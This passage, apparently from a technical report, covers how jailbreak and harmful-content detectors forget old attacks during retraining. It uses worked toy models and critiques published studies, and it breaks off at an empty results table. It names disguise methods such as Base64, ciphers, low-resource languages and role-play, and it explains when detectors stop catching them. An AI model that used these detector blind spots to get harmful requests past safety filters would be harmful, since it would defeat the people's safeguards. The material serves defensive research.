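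The published theory of learning under drift leads to the same exponent. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a learner that receives one example per step, while the distribution changes by at most Δ per step. If the learner uses the latest m examples (they write r for this number), the error is at most of the order of

√(ν/m) + mΔ,

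where ν measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The best m is proportional to ν^(1/3) · Δ^(−2/3), and the error is then of the order of (νΔ)^(1/3), which earlier researchers had shown to be the best possible. To translate this into weeks, note that a category with r examples a week drifts by c/r between one example and the next. Putting Δ = c/r into the formula makes the best m proportional to r^(2/3), and the window in weeks, m/r, proportional to r^(−1/3).

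So the rarer category needs a longer window, but that window contains fewer examples. With r 1,000 times smaller, the best window is ten times as long and holds a hundredth as many examples. An experiment on streams with few labels supports the prediction of fewer examples, but not of a longer window. In *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (2020), a window of 10,000 labelled examples was best when the researchers could label half of the stream. When they could label only 1%, a window of 100 worked better than one of 1,000. But 100 examples at 1% cover 10,000 items of the stream and 10,000 examples at 50% cover 20,000, so the best window did not get longer in time. The derivation applies to gradual drift, whereas the concepts in that study were temporary. This may explain the difference, because data from before a sudden change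 misleads the learner however few labels there are.

In practice nobody knows c, and Mazzetto and Upfal's main contribution is an algorithm that doesn't need it. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window until the estimates from the latest m examples and the latest 2m examples differ by more than sampling noise can explain. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of what the best window would have achieved, apart from a negligible logarithmic term. A follow-up, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), also estimates the sampling error from the data when learning how often each of a set of outcomes occurs.

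A detector owner who ran the 2023 algorithm on all traffic at once would probably still get a window suited to the common categories. A category that makes up 0.1% of the data can change a classifier's average error by at most 0.001, so it barely affects when the doubling stops. The owner could run the algorithm on each category separately, but then the rarest ones would have too few examples for the test to work. The test tolerates differences of up to four times the sampling error, a threshold of at least 4C/√m for m examples and some constant C. If C is 1 or more, this threshold exceeds the largest possible difference until m reaches 16. For a category with fewer than about 30 examples, the algorithm would therefore never detect drift and would keep lengthening the window until it ran out of data. That seems a sensible default for such a small category, unless the owner knows that its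 labels have changed.

### When a network ignores the weights

These figures describe how down-weighting changes the loss, but the weights can have little effect on a neural network that has fitted all of its training data. In that case, down-weighting harms the detection of old attacks less than the figures suggest, and is also less useful.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class by factors as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. After a majority vote over random starting points, on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% agreement among models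 that differed only in their starting point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) followed the same experiments and got consistent results.

The reason lies in the shape of the usual loss. Let m now be an example's margin, which is how far the network's raw score lies on the correct side of the boundary. Once m is fairly large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

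w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m + ln(1/w))).

A down-weighted example therefore has the same loss as a full-weight example whose margin is larger by ln(1/w). With d = 0.9, this difference is 2.7 for a 26-week-old example, which matters a great deal while margins are around 3. But a network that classifies all its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, which increases every margin. When margins reach 100, a difference of 2.7 barely affects where the boundary lies.

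In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there, which may be very slowly. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it means going from, say, 1,000 steps to a million. The bound is looser when the examples nearest the boundary have small weights, as examples of an old and difficult attack would.

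If no boundary separates the classes, the weights do change the final result. In the encoded-text example, the detector had to give harmful and harmless prompts the same score. Training could not increase the margins of both, so the weights determined which class the detector got right. Age weights are therefore likely to do the most damage to old attacks that closely resemble benign traffic.

The effect of weighting also depends on how long the model trains. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, while fine-tuning usually lasts 3 or 4. This is the closest of their experiments to a harmful-content detector, and it suggests that weights still affect detectors with short fine-tuning runs.

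Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied that phase with handwritten digits. They used two classes with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, a small network had learned to separate the two common classes from each other by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. When the researchers gave rare classes more weight, the network learned all of these distinctions more evenly, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time a network needs to learn a distinction within a group of equally sized classes is inversely proportional to

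w · √n,

where n is the number of examples per class and w is the weight of each. Applied loosely to the burst, this would mean that after 26 weeks, with each example at 0.065 of its original weight, the network needs about 15 times as long to learn the trick. If the owner stops training before then, the detector never learns it. A detector that starts from a general language model already recognises much of what it needs, so the real delay is probably shorter.

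Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation also restored some of the effect of weights. It penalises large parameters, which stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, restored none of the effect. They also saw some effect with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, but could not explain exactly why. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the strength of the restored effect then depends on settings unrelated to the weights. Two owners who both choose d = 0.9 could see quite different amounts of forgetting because one of them uses a larger L2 penalty.

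Changing the loss is another option. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall as a power of the margin, such as 1/m, instead of exponentially. With 1/m, an example with a weight of 0.065 needs 0.065 times the margin to reach the same loss, however large the margins become. The weights had more influence with these losses, even in networks that fitted all their data. That might suit an owner who uses weights to protect a rare category, but it would make forgetting worse if the weights were used to fade out old data.

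Small classifiers on top of a fixed model, such as linear probes, often cannot separate all of their data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed networks in which only the last layer is retrained and found that weights remain effective there. They calculated how much weight the rare class needs for its error to equal that of the common class. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input dimension, it needs a weight of 7 on their idealised data, although the common class is only 4 times as frequent. But a weight can equalise the errors only if the rare class's share of the data is more than half the ratio of dimensions to examples. With a last layer of 2,000 dimensions and a rare class of 0.1%, meeting this condition would take over a million examples.

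None of these experiments weighted examples by age, and most weighted whole classes rather than small categories within a class. It is uncertain how far their results apply to an old jailbreak that is one of many kinds of harmful prompt.

In Byrd and Lipton's tests, though, deleting examples had a clear effect, while weighting them did not. When they removed part of one class from the training data, the networks assigned more images to the other class, and reweighting the loss did not correct this. They concluded that a network that fits all its training data may learn only from where the examples lie, not from how densely they are packed. If so, an old example with a weight of 0.004 can still hold the boundary in place after long training, as long as it stays in the data. Sliding windows, random deletion and keeping only uncertain examples would then threaten the detection of rare attacks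 more than down-weighting does.

An owner can delete common examples instead of rare ones, so deletion is not always worse for the rare category. Stromberg and colleagues compared weighting with cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one. Both methods equalised the errors of the two classes, but weighting gave a much lower error on both, and its advantage was largest when data was scarce.

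### The case for down-weighting

One good reason to reduce the influence of old data is that its labels may be out of date. Suppose a company used to block questions about home brewing but now allows them. Its archive contains 1,000 such questions labelled harmful, and it adds 50 new ones labelled benign each week. If the detector gives all these questions the same score, the benign labels take 20 weeks to match the harmful ones in total weight when all examples are weighted equally, and 11 weeks when d = 0.9.

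The 2018 experiments by Hentschel and colleagues include a real text dataset with this feature. A simulated user marks 1,500 newsgroup messages as interesting or not, and the user's interests change every 300 messages. The error was 26.5% with exponential decay, 30.0% with a window and 29.5% with a uniform sample of the past. In the worst fifth of the batches, however, the error was slightly lower with the uniform sample (42.7%) than with exponential decay (43.3%).

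For a policy change, relabelling works better than either. If the owner relabels the 1,000 brewing questions, the next update fixes the problem without affecting other categories. Age weights take weeks to do the same, and they also reduce the influence of old examples of encoded text and role-play, although the policy on those has not changed. Down-weighting makes more sense when nobody can tell which old labels are wrong, or when relabelling would cost too much.

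Down-weighting old data also gives new attacks more influence in training. Hentschel and colleagues argue that in cumulative retraining, old data outweighs recent data. If a detector has two years of examples from a category that supplies 500 a week, a new burst of 40 makes up 0.08% of that category's weight when all examples count equally, and 0.8% when d is 0.9. That tenfold increase could determine whether a short training run learns the new attack at all. It comes partly from reducing the weight of earlier bursts, which had the same advantage when they were new, so the detector's owner has to weigh new rare attacks against old ones when choosing d.

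Down-weighting old examples doesn't save computing power as deleting them would, because every example still has to go through the model. Piet and colleagues, who used no decay, call for methods that need less computing power when retraining continues for several years. If all old data is kept, the dataset grows linearly and the total work grows faster. Five years of weekly cumulative retraining means processing 33,930 weeks' worth of data, compared with about 3,300 for a 13-week window.

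But rare categories account for very little of the archive's cost. If they make up 1% of the archive, deleting them all saves 1% of the cost. Nearly all of the saving comes from thinning out common categories, which have examples to spare. An owner can do that while keeping every rare example or setting a minimum quota per category.

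## How an update overwrites what the detector had learned

Keeping rare examples in an archive helps only if training uses them. Fine-tuning on new data alone can make the detector stop recognising an old attack, because the parameters it uses to recognise that attack also affect how it scores other inputs. Training on those inputs keeps changing the parameters, with no examples of the attack to reverse the change. Experiments on this mechanism have mostly used image classifiers and general language models, so applying their results to harmful-content detectors is partly inference.

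### Twelve harmless examples

A very small detector is enough to show the effect. It has one feature x, which is 1 for encoded text and 0 for anything else, with a weight w of 3 and a bias b of −1.5. Its score and its estimated probability of harm are

s = wx + b and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The detector flags an input when s is above zero, which is the same as p being above 0.5. An old attack in encoded text has s = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82, so the detector flags it.

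Programmers then start sending harmless encoded text, and the owner fine-tunes the detector on it one example at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1. The usual loss for a benign example is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the score is p. Each step therefore subtracts 0.1p from both the weight and the bias, which lowers the score of all encoded text by 0.2p.

| Benign examples so far | Weight | Bias | Score of the old attack | Probability |
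|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.69 | −1.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 2.42 | −2.08 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 2.26 | −2.24 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 2.21 | −2.29 | −0.09 | 0.48 |

After the twelfth example, the attack gets through. All twelve labels were correct, and harmless encoded text should pass. But this detector cannot distinguish one encoded text from another, so learning to accept the harmless ones made it accept the attack too.

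The update also affects attacks that contain no encoded text. Suppose the detector also has a role-play feature with a weight of 2. A role-play attack scored 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 before the update and scores 2 − 2.29 = −0.29 after it, so the detector now misses it. The new data contained no role-play and the role-play weight never changed, but the score fell because the update lowered the bias, which is added to every input's score.

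Encoded attacks in the update data would have pushed the score back up. A harmful example raises it by 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.04 when p is 0.82 and 0.10 when p is 0.48, so the correction grows as the detector gets worse at the attack. An attack that is absent from the data produces no correction, however low its score falls.

The same thing happens in larger networks. For a small step with learning rate η, the loss on an old example changes by approximately

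ΔL_old ≈ −η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new),

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, training on the new example makes the old one worse, which researchers call gradient interference. In a linear detector like this one, the old example's score changes by

Δs_old = −η · (p_new − y_new) · (x_old · x_new),

where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and each x includes a constant 1 for the bias. The encoded attack and the benign encoded text have two entries in common, so the product is 2. The role-play attack has only the constant in common with them, so its score falls half as much.

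### How replayed attacks change the outcome

The detector needs a way to tell the two kinds of encoded text apart. Suppose it gains a second feature that is 1 for harmful intent and 0 otherwise, with a starting weight of 0. Adding this feature makes no difference by itself, because it is 0 in every benign example and training on benign text therefore never changes its weight. The attack still gets through after 12 examples.

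Now the owner replays one old attack after each benign example. Each benign example lowers the encoding weight and the bias, while each attack raises both and the intent weight. After 12 of each, the attack scores 0.79 and benign encoded text scores 0.45, so the detector still flags both. After 24 of each, the attack scores 0.73 and benign encoded text scores −0.03, so the detector flags only the attack. The attack's score never drops below 0.6.

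With replay, the detector here needs twice as many benign examples before it stops flagging harmless encoded text. Replay also works only if the detector can represent the difference between the attack and the benign text. Without the intent feature, both would get the same score no matter how often the owner replayed the attack.

### Whether rare examples are more exposed

New data usually contains correctly labelled examples that resemble a common category, and these help the detector to retain it. A rare category may have no such support. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analyses data made up of many subpopulations, some so small that only one example of them appears in the training set. A learner often cannot work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise it. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i as

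Pr(correct on i after training on all data) − Pr(correct on i after training on all data except i).

One of his calculations uses 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner. With ten equally large classes, the best possible learner's error would be about 15%. The learner cannot memorise only the useful examples, because a single example is not enough to determine whether its subpopulation will appear again.

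By this definition, a detector that has memorised an attack depends on a single training example, and a version trained from the base model without that example will probably miss the attack. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. For a detector, this might include an attack that combines two unusual disguises.

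Feldman's theory covers a single training run, not a detector that continues training on other data. Some evidence suggests that rare examples are at a disadvantage even while they are still in the data. In an experiment described in *FOGO* (2026), five of the ten image classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset kept only 10% of their data. The gradients of the common and rare classes pointed in partly opposite directions throughout training, so a step that helped the common classes tended to hurt the rare ones. *FaLW* (2026) reports that unlearning, which deliberately removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, typically removes too little for common classes and too much for rare ones.

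Examples that a network learns late also seem easier to lose. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained ten image classifiers on half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and then on the other half, for 100 epochs each. They measured an example's learning speed as the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly. The networks rarely forgot examples they had learned early, but often began to misclassify those they had learned late as soon as training on the second half started. Learning speed had a correlation of 0.995 with the share of networks that remembered an example.

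That figure probably overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a single example will be forgotten, because it seems to come from averages over groups of examples. The researchers also counted an example as remembered only if the network classified it correctly after both tasks, so examples it never learned make slow examples look more forgotten. But the order itself looks robust, because it persisted when the researchers replayed 4%, 12% or 40% of the old data. Replaying more data preserved progressively slower examples.

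Hacohen and Tuytelaars's classes were all the same size, so they did not test rarity. Applying their result to rare attacks requires assuming that detectors learn rare categories late, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis's network did with handwritten digits, and that learning them late makes them easy to forget.

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested both assumptions. They grouped the CIFAR-100 images into 20 large classes, each with five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images, and divided the data into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it made no errors, then trained it on the second half and recorded when it forgot each image from the first. Across 20 random versions of the data, the network learned small subgroups much later than large ones, but subgroup size had little to do with how soon it forgot them.

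This is the most direct test of rarity here, and its result goes against the view that rare examples are always forgotten first. A subgroup of 32 images would have had about 16 in each half, so the test does not show what happens when the second round of training leaves a subgroup out entirely.

Their mathematical analysis does cover the case where the second half contains nothing from a rare group, though only for a linear classifier. The classifier then forgets an example from that group only if training continues indefinitely, but it forgets a mislabelled example much sooner. The analysis assumes that the rare group shares no features with the others, so x_old · x_new is close to zero and the example's score changes only through accumulated noise. A mislabelled example shares many features with correctly labelled examples of its own group, and each of them pushes its score towards the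 other label. An experiment on text agrees with the result for mislabelled examples. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one half of a set of film-review sentences and then on the other, the earliest forgotten sentences they list were all mislabelled.

An old attack could resemble either kind of example. If its format is unlike anything else in the traffic, it is close to the isolated example and might survive many updates. An encoded attack surrounded by harmless encoded text is more like the mislabelled example, because its neighbours have the opposite label, even though its own label is correct. So rarity alone may not cause forgetting. The detector will probably forget an attack most easily when the new data contains no examples of it but plenty of similar benign text.

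### What affects the size of the loss

Forgetting depends on both the number of steps and the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the small detector would lose the encoded attack after 114 benign examples instead of 12. The lower rate only delays the loss, because this detector cannot accept benign encoded text without losing the attack. A large network has more ways to fit new data. Maini and colleagues found that such networks could learn the second half without forgetting the first if the learning rate was very small, but could forget catastrophically if it was very large.

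A low learning rate can also keep a model from fully learning the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models for 2 or 10 epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. At the lower rate, the models forgot less but performed worse on the new task, even with more epochs. Short training runs don't reliably prevent forgetting either. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that the earliest studies of simple networks found drastic forgetting after a little training on new data.

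A detector may be less likely to forget an attack if that kind of text was already familiar to its base model. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers took a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, trained it further on chemistry text, and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of the earlier instruction examples. Loss increased more on examples that had been less familiar to the base model. If this carries over to detectors, they should be less likely to forget plainly worded requests about gambling than attacks in an invented cipher, which the base model has hardly seen.

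Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of language model and further training. Larger models generally forgot less after training on a specialist domain or on instructions, though only marginally in the specialist case. They also cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues that found the opposite. Overall, Harmon and colleagues saw far less forgetting from widely used training procedures than research on continual learning had suggested. It is hard to know whether the same holds for a detector fine-tuned on a narrow batch of new attacks.

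Many owners fine-tune with low-rank updates because these need less memory. Instead of changing a weight matrix W freely, the owner keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the detector uses

W + AB.

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 4 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B contain only 32,000. Restricting the possible changes in this way may reduce interference, and the owner can recover the old version by removing AB. But it does not guarantee that the detector will still catch an old attack. In the small detector, all twelve steps changed the weight and the bias by the same amount, so training moved them in a single direction, and that was enough to make the detector miss the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* tested both kinds of update on a jailbreak detector.

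The total change in the weights is also a poor guide to forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Some small weight changes caused a lot of forgetting and some large ones caused none, and various measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting.

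### Training on a model's own outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues found a much better predictor, the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task. For a detector with two possible verdicts, this is the average over new inputs of

p₀ · log(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) · log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)),

where p₀ is the old version's probability of harm and p is the new one's. In the digit experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In their language-model experiments, the figure was 71%. An owner could compute it without any old data, but a single average would not reveal which attack category the detector had lost.

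The finding might explain why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it produces itself, tends to cause less forgetting than training on answers from elsewhere. Learning from its own answers keeps the model close to its existing behavior. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions with answers from a larger model, its accuracy rose by 11.1 points on the new task and fell by an average of 38.5 points on unrelated tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points on the new task and lost nothing on the others. The unrelated tasks included two safety benchmarks, but these tested a model that writes answers, not a detector.

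Full reinforcement learning may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues got most of the benefit by having the model generate new answers at the start of each epoch and fine-tuning it on the correct ones. Answers generated only once, before training, did not protect the model from forgetting. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold, so the effect is better established than this explanation for it.

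Much of this advantage seems to depend on having many correct answers. In the digit experiment, the network only had to get even or odd right, so any even digit was a correct answer for an even one. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, ordinary fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A detector that gives only a verdict has one correct label for each input, so its training labels can't be chosen this way.

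In the small detector, training on sampled verdicts slows the update but doesn't change its direction. Ordinary training on a benign example pushes the score down in proportion to p. If the detector instead samples a verdict and trains on it only when it is correct, the average push is proportional to p(1 − p). At the first step, that is 0.15 instead of 0.82. The detector would lose the encoded attack after about 37 benign examples instead of 12, but in both cases this would happen when benign encoded text starts to pass.

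The results may apply more directly to detectors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, since many explanations can lead to the right verdict. An independent check rejected wrong answers in these experiments, so the results do not support self-labelling.

### Erased knowledge and displaced boundaries

A detector that misses an old attack may still contain most of what it needs to recognise it. In a neural network, the last layer draws a boundary between harmful and benign texts based on features, the activations that the inner layers compute for each text. An update may erase what the detector knew about an attack by changing the features so that they no longer distinguish it from benign text. Or it may leave the features able to distinguish the two but move the boundary so that the attack falls on the benign side.

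A variant of the small detector shows displacement. It has a weight of 1 for encoding and 2 for harmful intent, and its bias is still −1.5. The old attack again scores 1.5, and benign encoded text scores −0.5. After 36 more benign encoded examples, the attack's score falls just below zero, so the detector misses it. But the intent weight is still 2, so attacks still score 2 points higher than benign encoded text, and a threshold of −1 would separate them. In the original version, both kinds of text had the same score, so no threshold could have separated them.

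Displacement can look like total forgetting. Ariffin and colleagues fine-tuned a network-traffic detector on four batches in turn, each with different traffic classes, and its final accuracy on all classes was 0.52%. The two attack classes in the last batch made up the same share of the test set (1,181 of 227,723 examples), so the detector was apparently assigning nearly everything to them. Another method, iCaRL, reached 87.7%. It classifies without the usual last layer, assigning each input to the class whose stored examples have the most similar average features. This suggests that useful features can survive when the last layer fails, but iCaRL also trains on stored examples, which may have helped preserve those features.

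Including benign traffic in every batch raised the final accuracy of plain fine-tuning to 77.1%, but benign traffic made up 76.6% of the test set, so labeling everything benign would have scored almost as high. A harmful-content detector updated with benign prompts but no old attacks might likewise keep a low false positive rate while no longer detecting those attacks.

An owner can test whether knowledge survived an update by fitting a fresh linear classifier to the new version's internal features. The owner freezes the detector, runs old attacks and similar benign texts through it, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The held-out test matters because a linear classifier with 2,000 features can usually separate 60 examples whatever their labels. If the classifier does well on the held-out examples, the features still distinguish the old attacks from benign texts.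 The owner should repeat the test on the version from before the update and on the base model. If the base model's features work equally well, the result may reflect general knowledge of language instead of something that survived from the detector's training.

Quick relearning is another sign that the update did not erase everything. The owner fine-tunes a copy of the new version on a few old attacks, does the same with a detector that never trained on that category, and compares how many examples each needs. For instance, the copy might recover its recall after 10 examples while the other needs 200. Chen and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a little retraining revived abilities that language models seemed to have lost, and another in which a well-chosen prompt was enough. Harmon and colleagues caution that their measure of forgetting may include knowledge that a model still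 has but no longer produces when asked. For example, a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then add code, which makes the answer hard for an automatic scorer to find.

If only the boundary has moved, refitting the last layer on old attacks and similar benign texts may be enough. If the features are gone, the owner has to retrain the inner layers or return to an earlier version. In either case, the attack gets through until the detector is repaired. The owner needs stored examples of the attack to run these tests.

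## What studies of updated jailbreak and harmful-content detectors found

At least four studies have updated a detector of harmful text and published enough scores to check for forgetting. In two, the researchers kept all the old training data, and the detectors still caught nearly everything in the main test sets. In the other two, the researchers trained only on new data, and the most visible damage was that the detectors started flagging harmless text. None of the four tracked detection of a category with few training examples through later updates, so their results apply to rare attacks only indirectly.

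### Weekly retraining over ten months

Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from their simulation of daily use. Most of the others come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. The researchers relabelled that collection by hand because many of its supposed jailbreaks were long role-play stories that worked for only one request. Most of the jailbreaks contained no harmful request, so the researchers added a different one to each, which kept the detector from memorising the requests.

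The detector is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. When the researchers trained it only on the first month of data, drift raised its miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Retraining removed almost all of the loss. Each week, the researchers trained a new version on all the data so far and tested it on the following week's prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole test period was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for the detector that never changed. Labeling the training data with the previous version's verdicts instead of the correct labels made no difference. The researchers repeated these runs ten times with different random seeds, and the confidence intervals for the retrained detectors were less than 0.1 percentage points either way.

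Such high recall limits how much the detector can have forgotten. If the jailbreaks arrived at a steady rate, about 3,500 came after the first month, and the retrained detector missed around ten of them. It therefore cannot have forgotten any attack that was still common in the traffic. But the misses could include every attack in a small category, and Piet and colleagues do not report recall by attack category.

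Their test also leaves out attacks that people had stopped using. Each version of the detector is scored only on the next week's prompts, so a jailbreak that disappeared in April doesn't affect the November scores, even if the detector no longer recognises it. The simulated part of the dataset contains 74 distinct jailbreaks, with about 40 copies each on average. Anyone who retrained the detector could check for forgetting directly by running every weekly version on all the earlier jailbreaks.

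Self-labelling worked much worse when the first version had little training data. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelled detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the researchers report its recall at higher false positive rates.

| Updates after one week of initial data | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
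| Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months, own labels | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, true labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, all three self-labelled detectors did worse than the one that was never updated. At 0.3%, the one updated weekly did better and the other two did about the same. It is therefore unclear whether the updates did harm, especially since the researchers ran each of these experiments only once and the interval for a detector without updates was two points either way in the main experiment. It is much clearer that self-labelling lost most of the benefit of retraining, since retraining on true labels still gave 99.8%. This is probably because, as described earlier, attacks that the first version misses enter the training data as benign.

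Training on less data also lowered recall. With a month of initial labels and a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 99.8% to 96.8% when the researchers kept only the most uncertain tenth of the data, one percentage point lower than with the most uncertain half. They did not try a random tenth, so the drop could come from having fewer examples or from choosing the uncertain ones.

Piet and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model stayed frozen and only a final classification layer was retrained, so updates could not erase the model's features. With true labels, its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 99.9%, slightly higher than when the whole detector was retrained. For these human-written jailbreaks, a general language model's features seem to be good enough, and retraining only has to keep the decision boundary in the right place. With self-labelling, the same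 design's recall was 95.6%, below the 96.4% it had without updates.

### Updates with fifty examples of each attack

*AdaptiveGuard* comes closer to testing rare categories, because it used only about 50 training examples for each attack. The researchers first trained the detector, a small language model called GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, on about 19,000 short prompts from a public safety dataset called Aegis. They then disguised harmful prompts with ten jailbreak methods, including Base64 encoding, a Caesar cipher, translation into Zulu and several prompt templates. They updated the detector on one disguised prompt at a time, using low-rank updates and no old examples, and held out 50 prompts for each method for testing.

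The detector learned most of the attacks quickly, reaching its best recall after a median of two updates. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested it on 954 undisguised prompts (640 unsafe and 314 safe). After low-rank updates, its F1 on these prompts was about 0.85 regardless of which attack it had just learned, compared with 0.80 after full fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, updated with the low-rank method, also had a median F1 of 0.80. The researchers concluded that their detector forgets very little.

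F1 is a poor basis for this conclusion, because about two thirds of the test prompts are unsafe. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe prompts that the detector flags, FP the number of safe prompts that it flags, and FN the number of unsafe prompts that it misses. A detector that flags all 954 prompts has an F1 of 1,280/1,594, or 0.803.

The fully fine-tuned detector had an F1 score between 0.800 and 0.801 after learning each of the ten attacks. A working detector would be unlikely to score almost the same after learning such different attacks, so this one was probably flagging nearly every prompt. If it caught 636 of the 640 unsafe prompts and flagged every safe one, its F1 would be exactly 0.800.

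The low-rank version did better than that, but it is hard to say how much better because the paper gives no false positive rate for the updated detector. It does give the precision of a separate component that picks out unfamiliar prompts. The updated detector's average F1 was 0.852, but detectors with very different false positive rates could have that score.

| Recall on the 640 unsafe prompts | Safe prompts wrongly flagged, of 314 | False positive rate |
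|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7 | 2% |
| 85% | 93 | 30% |
| 95% | 179 | 57% |
| 100% | 222 | 71% |

The researchers also point out that F1 moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. This is some evidence of stability, but F1 can stay the same when two changes offset each other. For example, catching 30 more unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 40 more safe ones would leave F1 unchanged but raise the false positive rate by 13 points.

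The likely damage from these updates is false alarms, because every update example was a jailbreak labeled "unsafe". In the small detector from the previous section, a harmful example raises the bias and therefore the score of every input. Training only on harmful examples should therefore make a detector more likely to flag any input, including old attacks. A detector that flagged every input would also get 100% recall on the held-out jailbreaks.

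Low-rank updates seemed to preserve an ability that full fine-tuning destroyed, but it was probably the ability to recognise safe prompts. The experiment has little to do with forgetting attacks. The main test also restarted from the original detector before each new attack, so no version had learned one jailbreak before being trained on another.

They did run one sequence in which a single detector learned all ten attacks in turn. Its recall was 100% on every attack, or 98% on average when each round stopped early, and the researchers concluded that it could still detect the earlier ones. But by their description, they tested each attack right after the detector's update on that attack. Those results are the diagonal entries of the table R(i,j), which are R(1,1), R(2,2) and so on. Measuring forgetting requires the entries below the diagonal, such as the recall on the first attack after the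 tenth update.

In the version with early stopping, each round was supposed to end once the detector blocked 95% of the current attack, yet its recall was 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu. The researchers suggest that these attacks need more training. The detector may have run out of training prompts before reaching 95%. If recall was measured after the whole sequence rather than after each round, the low scores could be a sign of forgetting, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

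Ming and colleagues later ran the same method on their own data to compare it with Sangfor's system. For attacks that the method identified as unfamiliar, they trained the detector on their full batches, which included benign counterparts. It reached an F1 of 93.6 on classical Chinese and 94.5 on role-play, where flagging everything would have scored about 70 and 80, respectively. This suggests that a detector updated with low-rank training can learn an attack without flagging everything that looks like it, if the update includes benign examples. The comparison gives only one score per category, so it does not show what the detector lost from one update to the next.

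### Six rounds of cumulative retraining at Sangfor

The most complete record comes from Ming and colleagues, who tested seven successive versions of Sangfor's production detector on the same six categories, including those a version had not yet been trained on. Three categories cover requests disguised with classical Chinese, role-play, or systems of equations. The other three are defined by subject: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The training examples are synthetic, but the test prompts come mostly from real traffic.

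| F1 after round | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
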